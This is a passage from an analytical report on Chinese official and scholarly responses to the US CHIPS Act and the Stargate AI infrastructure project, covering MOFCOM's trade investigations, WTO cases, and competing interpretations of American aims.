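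The ministry names no WTO rule that the chip subsidies break, although it names such rules for several other industries in the same chapter. WTO law bans some subsidies outright, mainly those that a company gets only if it exports or uses domestic goods in place of imported ones. Most other subsidies for particular industries are legal unless another member can prove that they harm its interests, for example by driving its products out of a market. The American tax credits for electric cars and clean energy reward the use of American or North American materials and parts, so the ministry can put them in the banned category. A CHIPS Act grant depends on where the company builds its factory, and the ministry points to no clause that requires the company to buy American supplies.

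| Industry | MOFCOM's legal charge in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Banned subsidy; imported cars get worse treatment than American ones |
| Solar power | Bonus for American materials conflicts with the rules on banned subsidies |
| Clean energy | Requirements for American content break the rules on banned subsidies |
| Critical minerals | Subsidies may displace other countries' minerals; no rule named |
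| Aircraft | WTO judges found more than $5.3 billion of aid in breach of the rules |
| Semiconductors | Improper interference that harms other members; no rule named |

MOFCOM comes closest to a specific legal complaint about chips a few pages later, when it accuses the United States of failing to notify the WTO of many of its subsidy programs in high-tech industries, including semiconductors. WTO members must report their subsidies. MOFCOM does not single out the CHIPS Act, and failing to report a subsidy is much less serious than paying an illegal one.

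### Subsidy and hegemony

MOFCOM uses the word "hegemony" (霸权) mainly in the general assessment at the front and in its chapters on tariffs, sanctions and export controls. The word does not appear in the two pages on chip subsidies. In the section on supply chains, MOFCOM blames "hegemony and Cold War thinking" for American practices including tariffs, efforts to cut China out of supply chains, and huge subsidies for domestic industry. Elsewhere it accuses Washington of using export controls to consolidate its technological hegemony.

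The ministry thus describes the same subsidies as a product of hegemony in its general assessment and as an attempt to gain market leadership in its detailed pages. The difference may reflect the kind of text more than what officials believe. An opening assessment has to make a political case, whereas pages about a particular subsidy may one day have to hold up in a legal dispute. The detailed pages are therefore better evidence of what MOFCOM would be willing to argue before a WTO panel, and they fit the industrial-policy reading.

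Neither account includes the breakout reading, which holds that Washington hopes to use AI to gain a permanent lead. The 2025 report mentions AI mainly in connection with export controls, describing it as an industry that the United States prevents other countries from developing freely.

### The complaint of January 2025

On 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office, MOFCOM answered a press question about cheap American chip imports. According to Global Times' *Chinese chip industry has right to file application* (2025), the ministry said Chinese makers of mature-node chips had told it that the Biden administration's subsidies gave American companies an unfair advantage, and that these companies were selling such chips in China at low prices. MOFCOM called the concerns reasonable, said the Chinese companies had the right to apply for an investigation, and promised to assess any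 application under Chinese law and WTO rules.

The question concerned anti-dumping and countervailing duties. A government can charge an anti-dumping duty when foreign companies export goods for less than a fair price, usually the price they charge at home. It can charge a countervailing duty to offset a foreign subsidy. For either duty, it must first show that the imports have harmed its own producers, but it does not need to win a case at the WTO. A countervailing duty would have been China's most direct way to penalize the CHIPS Act's subsidies.

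The China Semiconductor Industry Association was more explicit the same day. It complained that the CHIPS Act had aggressively supported the expansion of American chip production and made the world market less stable (Cheng, 2025, *China semiconductor body backs anti-dumping probe*). The association offered its support to foreign chip companies operating in China as well as to Chinese ones. Like MOFCOM, it objected to an unfair advantage, much as a South Korean chipmaker could have, and did not accuse the United States of wanting to hold China back.

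Little of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing money, however, can have lowered the price of chips already on sale in China in January 2025. Washington reserved only a small share of it for mature-node chips and pays companies in stages. American companies might have cut prices because they expected the subsidies, but that would be difficult to prove.

### The dumping investigation

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association filed a petition on behalf of the domestic industry on 23 July, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). MOFCOM opened the investigation on 13 September. The case formally covered only dumping, not the subsidies behind January's complaint, so the ministry did not have to prove that the CHIPS Act had lowered prices.

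Analog chips handle continuous signals such as voltage, sound or temperature. The investigation covers two types, interface chips and gate drivers, made with processes of 40 nanometers and above, according to Xinhua's *China launches anti-dumping probe into certain U.S. analog IC chips* (2025). Interface chips pass signals between parts of a device, and gate drivers switch the larger transistors that control power in motors and chargers. Both are ordinary industrial products, very different from the processors that companies use to train AI models.

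According to the petitioners' figures, which MOFCOM published as preliminary evidence, imports from the United States rose by 37% between 2022 and 2024 while their price fell by 52%. If the 37% refers to the number of chips, Chinese buyers spent about a third less on them in 2024 than in 2022 (1.37 × 0.48 is about 0.66). A price drop of that size would hurt Chinese competitors. But prices may have been unusually high in 2022, soon after the pandemic chip shortage. To justify a duty, the ministry would have to separate the effect of dumping from an ordinary fall in the market.

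A Chinese customs rule could make such a duty more awkward for Washington, because the duty would penalize the production on American soil that the CHIPS Act pays companies to expand. *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (蒋, 熊 and colleagues, 2025), a briefing by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, reports that in April 2025 the national industry association advised importers to declare a chip's origin as the place where its wafer was processed, wherever it was later packaged. A chip that an American company makes in Taiwan therefore counts as Taiwanese, while one from a factory in Texas counts as American. MOFCOM has not presented penalizing American production as its aim, and the rule applies to all chip imports.

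In its public explanation of the case, before mentioning the petition, MOFCOM accused the United States of abusing export controls and national security to "maliciously block and suppress" China's chip products and AI industry. These accusations have no bearing on whether American companies sold interface chips too cheaply, but they suggest that the ministry regarded the investigation partly as retaliation, even if the industry's complaint was genuine.

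### Announcement No. 50

On the same day, MOFCOM (商务部, 2025) opened an anti-discrimination investigation in Announcement No. 50, using a procedure under China's Foreign Trade Law for examining and answering foreign measures that single out China. The investigation covers American tariffs on Chinese chips since 2018, export controls since 2022, restrictions under the CHIPS Act, and May 2025 guidance against using Huawei's Ascend processors or training Chinese AI models on American chips. The ministry also reserved the right to examine any other discriminatory restriction on Chinese chips, from design and materials to final use.

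The entry on the CHIPS Act covers limits on companies' and individuals' trade and investment in "relevant fields" in China, which fits the guardrails, and does not mention the grants or the tax credit. This focus suits Chinese law, which allows China to respond to discriminatory "prohibitions, restrictions or other similar measures". A grant for a factory in Ohio is hard to describe in those terms. But MOFCOM had also concentrated on the restrictions in 2022, when it could object to any part of the act.

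Interested parties had 20 days to ask for a hearing and 30 days to send comments, and the American government had 30 days to request talks. MOFCOM can send questionnaires and inspect sites before it issues a report or a ruling. An investigation normally lasts three months, which would have ended this one on 13 December 2025, but the ministry can extend it in special circumstances. If the ministry finds discrimination, China may take "corresponding measures", which the law does not define.

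A dispute with Canada shows what form such measures can take. In August 2024 Canada announced tariffs of 100% on Chinese electric cars and 25% on Chinese steel and aluminum. MOFCOM opened its first anti-discrimination investigation that September and ruled against Canada on 8 March 2025. Twelve days later China began to charge tariffs of 100% on Canadian rapeseed oil, oil cakes and peas, and 25% on pork and seafood. These tariffs hurt Canadian farmers and fishing companies, which had nothing to do with electric cars. An American case about chips could likewise end in duties on some other product.

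In the Canadian case, MOFCOM considered whether the policy was aimed at China, whether Chinese companies had a fair chance to object, and whether the tariffs applied only to Chinese goods. By those standards, the guardrails would probably count as discriminatory. The U.S. government could reply that they also cover other countries and that it took comments on the draft rules. A neutral judge might give that reply weight, but MOFCOM is both the complainant and the judge in this procedure.

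蒋 and colleagues think the procedure is more than a political gesture because the ministry can use it to collect evidence for a future list of countermeasures on chips, and Chinese companies can use the same evidence in American courts or to support a WTO complaint. The lawyers also say the Canadian ruling made the European Union and Japan postpone their own measures, but they give no evidence for this. Their firm advises companies on trade cases, so it has some interest in making a new procedure look powerful.

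When China's Ministry of Commerce announced this investigation, it accused the United States of "containment and suppression" and named advanced computing chips and AI among the industries affected. Eight months earlier, it had been discussing unfair subsidies. The two positions are compatible, because a government can subsidize its own industry and restrict a rival's, but the emphasis had shifted. The ministry's complaints about chips now also included AI, which they had not in 2022. The ministry presented AI as a Chinese industry under attack and again made no claim about a permanent American lead.

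MOFCOM probably chose the date of both announcements partly because American and Chinese officials were due to begin trade talks in Spain the next day, 14 September. Washington had just added more Chinese companies to its export control list, and MOFCOM said this raised questions about American intentions. The dumping petition was already seven weeks old, so the ministry had not invented that complaint for the talks, but two open investigations gave Chinese negotiators something they could offer to drop.

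### The truce and after

MOFCOM continued the dumping case for at least a few weeks. It sent questionnaires to foreign exporters, Chinese producers and Chinese importers on 22 October, according to *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025), a notice from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce opened consultation on anti-dumping investigation* gives 28 November as the deadline for replies. Trump and Xi had agreed on a truce before that deadline.

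According to the White House's summary of the deal, dated 1 November, China promised to end investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including anti-dumping cases. The dumping case fits that description, but Announcement No. 50 fits it less well because it targets American government measures rather than companies. China's steps that month included suspending port fees on American ships and some export controls on rare earths and superhard materials, and resuming imports of American soybeans and logs. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心) did not list either chip investigation among the headline measures in its bulletin of 17 November.

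It is unclear whether MOFCOM has since ended, extended or shelved either case, and neither a passed deadline nor a long silence would show which. The normal term of the anti-discrimination investigation ran out in December 2025. The dumping investigation was due to finish by 13 September 2026, but the ministry could extend it by six months, to March 2027.

If the commerce ministry quietly set its cases aside, it would at least match what the United States did. On 23 December 2025, American trade officials ended a nearly year-long inquiry into China's chip industry by finding its practices unfair, but put off new tariffs until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

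Despite the truce, MOFCOM began two trade barrier investigations on 27 March 2026, one into American practices that disrupt supply chains and one into obstacles to trade in green products. Such investigations are a separate Chinese procedure for examining foreign practices that may harm Chinese companies or break trade agreements. The practices in question include bans on high-tech exports to China and curbs on investment in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026). Xinhua does not mention the CHIPS Act, though "curbs on investment" is broad enough to cover the guardrails.

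At the end of September MOFCOM extended both investigations by three months, to 27 December 2026, citing the complexity of the cases. The announcement came days after a new round of trade talks (AsiaOne, *China extends two trade barrier probes into US till December 27*, 2026). An extension lets the ministry maintain a threat without carrying it out or withdrawing it.

Beijing similarly suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers need, for a year in November 2025. A year later it renewed the suspension for only two months, until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's own institute, called the renewal a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Exports to the American military remained banned throughout.

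### The clean-energy ruling and the case China did not bring

China has challenged other American subsidies at the WTO, and on 30 January 2026 it won a case against four energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, another of Biden's laws from August 2022. China filed its complaint in March 2024, and the WTO set up a panel that December. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR 2026), the panel found that the credits treated imported goods worse than American ones and were banned subsidies. It rejected the American argument that the credits were necessary to protect public morals, including norms against unfair competition.

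The American office called part of the reasoning absurd and complained that the panel had ignored the harm done by China's industrial policies and excess capacity. Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO panel ruling in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026) reports that MOFCOM praised the ruling as objective and impartial and urged the United States to correct its practices promptly.

By June 2025 China had brought 20 WTO cases against the United States, according to the 2025 report, but none was about the CHIPS Act's subsidies. Eleven concerned American trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties, and five concerned tariffs. Two dealt with subsidies for renewable energy and electric cars, one with Chinese poultry, and one with export controls on chips.

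MOFCOM gives no reason for this in the report. One possible explanation is that winning a WTO case now achieves much less. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, leaving it with no members, so a losing government can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. The United States had made nine such appeals by the middle of 2025. But the same obstacle did not stop China from pursuing the clean-energy case.

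The burden of proof is a more likely explanation. In the clean-energy case, China could point to the requirement for American content and did not have to show that any Chinese company had lost sales. To challenge the CHIPS Act, it would probably have had to prove actual harm while many of the new factories had yet to produce anything. A long argument about the effects of chip subsidies would also have invited questions about China's own subsidies.

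The guardrails, which MOFCOM objects to more, would also be difficult to challenge at the WTO, because the main WTO rules against discrimination protect goods, while the guardrails restrict where a company may build factories. Samsung's agreement not to expand in China, for example, does not raise the US tariff on Chinese chips. MOFCOM used Announcement No. 50 to get around this gap in the WTO rules, which China's Foreign Trade Law does not have.

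## Chinese scholars on the purpose of the CHIPS Act

MOFCOM has objected more to the guardrails than to the subsidies, but it has said little about why it thinks Congress combined them. Many Chinese scholars describe the grants and tax credits as help for American industry and the guardrails as a move against China, but they disagree about which matters more. Some economists see a fairly ordinary subsidy program with a sanction attached. Several specialists in international relations see a single campaign, with the subsidies also directed against China. Other scholars mainly doubt that the money will bring many factories back to the United States.

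### Ordinary subsidies with an unusual condition

*The Impact of the U.S. CHIPS and Science Act of 2022* (2024) gives the fullest economic assessment. Shi, Hong and Liu, of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, published it in the academy's Bulletin. They trace the act to two causes. The first is America's falling share of world chip manufacturing, which the American chip industry blamed on other governments' generous incentives. The second is American anxiety about China's rise, which they follow from Obama's turn toward Asia through Trump's tariffs to Biden's naming of China as the main competitor.

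They treat the act's subsidies and tax credit as standard tools of industrial policy, but they see the guardrails attached to that money as a continuation of earlier technology sanctions. In their view, the guardrails serve American hegemony by keeping important companies from expanding in China, which pushes China out of the supply chain.

Shi and colleagues cite American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s as a precedent. The comparison supports the claim that Washington acts against successful competitors. Because Japan was an ally, it also suggests that the United States may be defending its market share against any competitor that threatens it. The study contains little direct evidence of what Congress wanted. It also describes the guardrails as covering plants that make chips of 14 nanometers and below, although the final rule also limits plants that make less advanced chips.

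Other Chinese scholars see a similar mixture of aims. In *U.S. CHIPS Act Serves No One*, a commentary published on a Peking University site six days after Biden signed the act, Sun and Wang (2022) wrote that it was meant to stimulate the American chip industry and keep America's technological supremacy. In *美国芯片补贴"护栏条款"对中国的影响及应对建议* (roughly, "The effects on China of the 'guardrail clauses' in American chip subsidies, and suggested responses"), the legal scholar Ding Ru (2024) calls the guardrails an important part of America's strategy for developing its own industry, but thinks their main purpose is to restrict investment, expansion and technology licensing in China.

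### The estimated damage to China

Shi and colleagues estimate that the act would reduce China's GDP by 0.09 to 0.71 percentage points in the short term. China's GDP was about ¥100 trillion in 2020, so that is roughly ¥90 billion to ¥710 billion. They based the estimate on an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other.

China's tables do not list chips as a separate industry, so the economists first had to separate them out. Chip manufacturing and packaging had sales of ¥507 billion in 2020, about 11% of the wider electronic components sector. Chip design had sales of ¥378 billion, about 7% of software and information technology services. Shi and colleagues then calculated how much of the chip industry's output other industries use, directly and through their suppliers. In a simplified example, if chipmakers sell 5% of their output to carmakers and 30%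 to component makers, and component makers sell half of their output to carmakers, the car industry uses 20% of chip output (5% plus half of 30%). The industries most exposed to chip manufacturing include communication equipment, computers and car parts.

Finally, they compared the economy before and after a hypothetical shutdown, a technique called hypothetical extraction. In the first scenario, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which supplied about 10% of China's chip imports, stop all chip exports to China. In the second, Taiwan and South Korea join the embargo. The range presumably runs from the first scenario to the second.

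The CHIPS Act doesn't stop anyone from selling chips to China, and its guardrails allow foreign factories there to keep running. The 0.71-point estimate therefore measures the damage a severe embargo might do, and anyone who quotes it as the damage from the CHIPS Act is misusing it. Shi and colleagues say that American pressure on China's advanced chips would continue without the act, as it had against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

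Another Chinese study suggests that the upper figure may be high even for an embargo. In *国际禁运联盟、供应链中断风险与我国宏观经济易损性* (roughly, "International embargo alliances, supply chain risk and China's economic vulnerability"), Cui Lianbiao and colleagues (2022) found that losing all chip imports would lower China's GDP by 0.49% that year, cut exports by about 8% and put some 1.36 million people out of work. They found that an embargo by the United States alone would have a limited effect. Their model covers 13 regions and 12 sectors and lets prices and trade adjust. Input-output models usually assume that industries need inputs in fixed proportions, which tends to exaggerate the loss when buyers can find substitutes.

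Both teams expect countries outside an embargo to gain sales. Cui and colleagues find that South Korea would lose considerably more than the United States by joining one, which gives Beijing a reason to seek closer ties with Seoul. Shi and colleagues expect the damage to fade over the longer term as other exporters replace American suppliers and China makes more of its own chips.

### Advice that resembles the American law

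Shi and colleagues recommend that Beijing put more money into its national chip investment fund, give research stable long-term support, and organize state laboratories and universities around the hardest problems. They want a national center to plan the industry's development. They also want more training, citing a forecast by China's chip association that the shortage of workers would grow from 250,000 in 2022 to 300,000 in 2025.

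Their advice on foreign companies is more confrontational. They say Beijing should blacklist firms that threaten national security or disrupt the market, and offer tax breaks, credit and subsidies to those that build factories in China. These incentives, together with access to Chinese customers, should be worth more to a company than the benefits of building in America. The scholars also hope to divide the American-led chip alliances by appealing to companies' interests.

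Most of what Shi and colleagues recommend is what the CHIPS Act does, with the countries reversed. MOFCOM had complained of "differentiated" support, and they propose much the same thing. They can defend it as a response to American pressure, but they would struggle to argue that paying a company to choose one country over another is illegitimate in itself. Their advice is about chips in general. They list AI with smartphones and electric cars among the industries that would suffer from a chip shortage, and do not suggest that Washington is seeking a permanent lead through AI.

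### Technology policy as war

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, and Wang Biye, a master's student there, see a much more hostile purpose in the act. Their article, *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* (roughly, "America's strategy of turning technology competition with China into war," 2025), starts from the theory that major wars are most likely when a rising power approaches the strength of the leading one, which may attack first if it fears decline. Cai and Wang argue that the United States is making such an attack through technology policy to preserve its hegemony.

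They cite the rise in China's GDP from 40% of America's in 2010 to 64% in 2023 as evidence of American decline. But in the World Bank data they use, the ratio peaked at about 75% in 2021. By this measure China was falling further behind when Washington introduced its main chip restrictions, although American officials may have been thinking about longer trends.

Cai and Wang divide American policy into defensive measures, which strengthen the United States, and offensive measures, which hold China back. The defensive measures include national technology plans, science education, easier visas for skilled workers, research funding and tax credits that encourage advanced industries to build at home. The two scholars sort the offensive measures into categories borrowed from writing on military coercion, including Robert Pape's study of bombing campaigns. They leave out two of the categories,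 decapitation and intimidation, because they consider them rare in technology competition.

Cai and Wang's definitions suggest that the CHIPS Act's grants and tax credit are defensive and its other parts are offensive, though the two scholars do not classify the parts themselves. The last column of the table applies the offensive categories to those other parts.

| Offensive strategy | Its aim in war | Cai and Wang's technology examples | Closest part of the CHIPS Act |
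|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Wear down the enemy's resources | Limits on investment and research exchange | Bans on expanding in China and on joint research |
| Punishment | Inflict pain until the enemy gives up | Shutting Chinese firms out of telecommunications markets | None |
| Denial | Weaken the enemy's ability to fight | Export controls on advanced chips | Ban on licensing sensitive know-how |
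| Risk | Create a danger of escalation to force concessions | Technology alliances that isolate China | Money for chip cooperation with friendly governments |

In *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (roughly, "American chip containment of China from a geo-technological perspective"), another Fudan professor, Zhao Minghao (2023), goes further and treats the subsidies as part of the containment. Zhao calls them "internal balancing", the international relations term for building up one's own strength against a rival, as opposed to recruiting allies. Zhao thinks the deeper aim of American chip policy is to make China's chip technology and industry stagnate or even regress, which would also weaken China in AI and quantum computing.

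Zhao supports this with statements by American officials. In July 2022 the commerce and defense secretaries urged Congress to pass the chip bill, warning that China had invested $150 billion in chips since 2014 and could have nearly 25% of world capacity by 2030. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said that without the law America would probably lose its place as the world's leading economy and innovator. In September Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should widen its lead as far as possible. The next month Washington imposed its sweeping export controls.

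These quotations show that competition with China helped the CHIPS Act pass. However, the arguments made to Congress were for building more chips in America, and politicians often mention a foreign rival to win votes for domestic spending. Sullivan's speech and the October controls are much better evidence that the United States intended to slow China, but they concern a different policy. Zhao also describes the act's promises of factory jobs and stronger supply chains, which would have appealed to people in Ohio or Arizona whatever China was doing.

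Neither Zhao nor Cai and Wang describe the CHIPS Act as part of a plan to use AI to gain a lead from which China could never recover. Someone looking for this "breakout" reading would turn first to Sullivan's speech and to a passage on AI in Cai and Wang. Cai and Wang say that new technology can have winner-takes-all effects, and that a country with an early advantage in AI can use it to speed up research in other fields and so increase its lead. But they expect both the leading power and the rising one to benefit from this, and they argue that the spread of technology is shifting power toward China. They say Washington wants to keep its hegemony and widen the gap.

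### Where the guardrails fit

The guardrails are awkward for the division between defense and offense because, unlike an export control, the restriction is a term of the subsidy.

Suppose a Korean memory maker that received a grant without conditions would build one new plant in America and another in China. With the guardrails, it builds only the American plant. The grant is the defensive part of the policy, and the guardrails, which prevent the plant in China, are the offensive part. If the company had no plans to expand in China, or other rules already stopped it, the guardrails would do China little harm.

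By this measure, the guardrails may have been less offensive in practice than they look, because export controls made it difficult to equip any advanced factory in China after October 2022. The guardrails could still matter for companies such as Samsung and TSMC, which had temporary exemptions from those controls. The controls were looser for mature-node chips, but the guardrails were looser for them too.

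NIST also meant the clause to keep American money from strengthening rival chip industries, a defensive purpose that Cai and Wang's scheme could easily leave out. That purpose doesn't fully explain the clause, since the ban on joint research also covers work the grant doesn't fund. Ding describes the clause as a restriction on China inside a strategy for American industry, which seems more accurate than either label alone.

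A more general problem is that Cai and Wang describe even research grants and science education as defensive measures in a technology war, so no American support for industry could count against their theory. Their best answer is that they judge the whole pattern, including tax credits aimed at fields where China is advancing quickly, such as electric cars. That is a fair reason to suspect rivalry, but a government worried about jobs or imports would also support those industries.

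The historian Liu Guozhu, writing in the same issue of the journal as Cai and Wang, attributes the act to causes within the United States. Liu argues that the 2008 financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests exposed the loss of factories, weak employment, inequality and dependence on foreign supplies. Liberals and conservatives began to call for industrial policy, and every administration since Obama's has tried to revive advanced manufacturing. Liu's argument explains why American support for subsidies began well before the chip controls, but it is less able to explain the ban on expanding in China.

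### Whether the factories will come back

Chinese scholars who doubt the act often start with cost. Shi and colleagues cite an American industry estimate that building a chip plant in the United States and running it for ten years costs 30% more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 50% more than in mainland China. They conclude that the subsidies are too small and cannot last.

A hypothetical plant might cost $13 billion over ten years in America and $10 billion in Taiwan, with construction and equipment making up half of the American cost. A grant for 10% of construction and equipment, plus the original 25% tax credit, would be worth about $2.3 billion, which leaves a gap of $700 million. With the credit now at 35%, the support comes to about $2.9 billion and nearly closes the gap. The same plant would cost about $8.7 billion in mainland China, so the support would fall well short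 there. The cost argument was therefore stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least against Taiwan and South Korea.

Zhang Xinzhi and Tang Qiaoying (2023), in *拜登政府的芯片产业政策* (roughly, "The Biden administration's chip industrial policy"), argue more broadly that the policy will fail. Zhang was a doctoral student in politics at East China Normal University and Tang a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. They borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that a government cannot gather market information fast enough to plan well. Washington designed the subsidies during the chip shortage of 2020, but by the time Congress passed them, phone and car chips were in surplus and TSMC and the American memory maker Micron were cutting investment.

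They also expect companies to spend money on winning subsidies instead of making chips. Qualcomm, AMD and Intel together spent $18 million on lobbying in 2021, and Intel hired 39 lobbyists in 2022 while hoping for $12 billion in support. Government money could end up with shareholders too. The Commerce Department barred recipients from spending grants on share buybacks, but a company can use the grant to build a factory and spend its own cash on buybacks.

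Labor is another obstacle. TSMC delayed its Arizona plant by about six months because it could not find enough skilled workers, and Congress's new training fund would take years to help. Zhao gives an estimate that American chip companies will need up to 300,000 skilled workers by 2030. China's chip association expected China to be short of the same number in 2025. Zhang and Tang add that export controls can work against the subsidies. American chip equipment makers were moving production abroad partly to avoid the controls, and the overseas share of KLA's assets rose from 44% in 2015 to 66% in 2020.

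Some of these arguments have good replies. A factory takes years to build and runs for decades, so a surplus in 2023 is weak evidence that its chips will be unwanted in 2030. A government that wants protection against a war or an earthquake in East Asia may also accept higher costs, as it does when it stores oil. Companies did respond to the law, and dozens of projects won grants. *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025), a paper in a Brookings Institution economics journal, estimates that the law directly and indirectly created 30,000 to 45,000 jobs. That is a modest number for a $52.7 billion program, but jobs were only one of its aims, and the program has not yet had its full effect.

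Zhang and Tang, who are critical of American industrial policy, say it has become increasingly aggressive toward other countries and has drawn foreign investment away from China. They also see an advantage for Beijing, because Washington can no longer credibly accuse China of unfair competition for having its own industrial policy. Their argument is similar to MOFCOM's charge of double standards, but they also suggest that China should use the opportunity to subsidize more.

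Some economists see the act as a move against China. In *US moves will only backfire and spur China in high-tech*, Liu Jianli (2022), who works on industrial economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institute, describes the act as part of an "anti-China campaign" and says America is turning chips into a weapon. In *The U.S. Chip Bill May Have Adverse Effects*, Yang (2022) of Nanjing University combines this view with the industrial-policy reading, calling the act a non-market industrial policy directed at China.

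The calmest accounts come from technical specialists who want to learn from the law. In *美国《2022年芯片法案》简析与启示* (roughly, "A brief analysis of the American CHIPS Act of 2022 and its lessons"), Yang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a program to develop the American industry and secure its supplies. Most of them work at China's State Radio Monitoring Center, and they look for useful experience in the program's funding, research and training. As recently as July 2026, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), of China's National Institute of Metrology, were studying their institute's American counterpart for lessons in *NIST's experience and implications in promoting semiconductor industry development*. These specialists may still think the American policy is hostile, but they evidently think some of it works.

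Two Chinese studies analyzed the act with the same computer technique, latent Dirichlet allocation, and drew different conclusions. The technique finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. 孙 and 李 (2025), in *采用LDA模型的美国《芯片与科学法案》主题挖掘及分析* (roughly, "Mining the themes of the CHIPS and Science Act with an LDA model"), found eight topics, mainly about the chip industry, funding conditions, education, supply chains and scientific facilities. They called the act supportive in character but "zero-sum" in essence, which is their own interpretation, since the technique only identifies topics. *主题视角下的美国《2022年芯片法案》半导体管理与激励政策研究* (roughly, "Chip management and incentives in the CHIPS Act of 2022, seen through its themes") found 15 topics and drew lessons for China from the act's incentives, training and oversight.

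### The Intel stake

On 22 August 2025 the United States government became Intel's largest shareholder. According to AEI's *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall?* (2025), the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% by converting promised CHIPS Act subsidies into shares. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, puts the investment at $8.9 billion. The government agreed to vote as Intel's management directs, and it dropped the conditions on the grants when it converted them into permanent capital.

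The Intel deal came after the studies by Shi, Zhang, Zhao, Cai and their co-authors, but it affects their arguments. It strengthens Zhang and Tang's point that Washington can no longer lecture China about industrial policy, since China's chip fund, which Shi and colleagues want enlarged, also buys shares in companies. The deal partly answers their worry about companies capturing public money, because taxpayers now gain if Intel's shares rise. But a company has more reason to build when its grant depends on finishing stages of a factory than when it can keep the money regardless.

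Zhao, or Cai and Wang, could see state ownership of a leading chipmaker as mobilization for a long conflict. That is harder to argue because the government promised to vote with management, giving up the most obvious way of directing the company. Owning Intel shares also does not by itself restrict China. If the conditions Washington dropped included the ban on expanding in China, the deal would have kept the subsidy and removed the sanction, the opposite of what one would expect if the purpose were containment.

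## Chinese commentary on Stargate in 2025

Chinese ministries protested the CHIPS Act before Biden signed it, but they do not appear to have protested Stargate. Chinese commentary on Stargate in 2025 came mostly from a Global Times reporter, an opinion writer, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an analyst at a state think tank. They disagreed about what kind of project Stargate was. The two researchers described a national program in which the American government joins with companies and laboratories to develop AGI, while the think tank analyst described a business that needed customers, foreign markets and affordable steel.

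### The launch and the foreign ministry

Ni, who covered the launch for the Global Times, gave readers several reasons to see Stargate as a company project. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, would chair it. OpenAI and Microsoft were already planning a data center of the same name in March 2024, under Biden, and that autumn OpenAI warned the Commerce Department that slow permits could delay construction. Ni also cited Bloomberg's figure for SoftBank's cash, ¥3.8 trillion, or about $24 billion. The partners had promised to begin deploying $100 billion immediately, so much of the money would have to come from lenders and other investors.

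At the Chinese foreign ministry's regular briefing the next day, reporters asked about Trump's tariffs, the Panama Canal and TikTok, according to the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025* (2025). Bloomberg's reporter mentioned Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, but only as a possible buyer of TikTok. Nobody asked about Stargate, and the ministry's transcripts for 23, 24 and 27 January contain no questions about it either. The briefings then stopped for the Spring Festival until 5 February.

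The ministry sometimes leaves questions out of its transcripts, so a reporter may have asked about Stargate. But Chinese state outlets often ask questions that let a spokesperson raise a subject the ministry wants to discuss. That week they asked about Davos, the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the water Japan was releasing from Fukushima, so the ministry had several chances to criticize Stargate if it wanted to.

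The Chinese foreign ministry had criticized American AI policy a week before Stargate's launch. At the briefing of 14 January, spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing export controls on AI to "maliciously suppress China", in response to new American rules. *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025) reports that Guo also said the United States was imposing a hierarchy on other countries in AI to maintain its hegemony, and that it wanted to deprive China and many developing countries of their right to technological progress. This fits the containment reading, since Guo described export controls as a means of suppressing China.

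The ministry attacked limits on what China could buy but, as far as the transcripts show, did not comment on what American companies planned to build at home. Its spokesmen had made a similar distinction in 2022, when they called American development the country's own business. The ministry may also have kept quiet for diplomatic reasons, since Xi had just sent Vice President Han Zheng to Trump's inauguration and Mao Ning kept telling reporters that Beijing hoped for steady relations.

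### Leadership, standards and doubtful money

Two weeks after the launch, the Global Times printed an opinion piece by Zhu Shuai (2025), *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数* (roughly, "It is uncertain whether America can open the 'Stargate'"). The newspaper identified Zhu only as a "science and technology worker", a broad term that could describe a laboratory technician or an official.

Zhu called the $500 billion plan a gamble and asked what Washington hoped to gain from it. Zhu's answer was mostly about commercial benefits. More data centers would ease the shortage of compute, which OpenAI had blamed for product delays, and bring orders to suppliers of electrical and cooling equipment. Zhu cited a McKinsey forecast that spending on such equipment for data centers could exceed $250 billion over five years. Zhu also said that hospitals, banks, factories and makers of self-driving cars would get better AI.

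Zhu was more suspicious when writing about American leadership. Because Trump had said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States, Zhu thought Washington would probably tighten its export controls on AI chips and software to put pressure on competitors. Zhu thought the final aim was to strengthen America's technological advantage, dominate AI governance and technical standards, and weaken competitors' say in international rules.

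Technical standards can matter a great deal commercially. If most of the world's software is built for American chips and data formats, a Chinese company has to adapt its products or do without those customers. But companies can adapt to a standard or promote a rival one, and governments can renegotiate rules. Writing the rules therefore gives a country a strong position, but not a lead from which nobody can recover, so Zhu's article does not support the breakout reading. It combines industrial policy with a prediction of containment, and Zhu called the new controls likely rather than certain.

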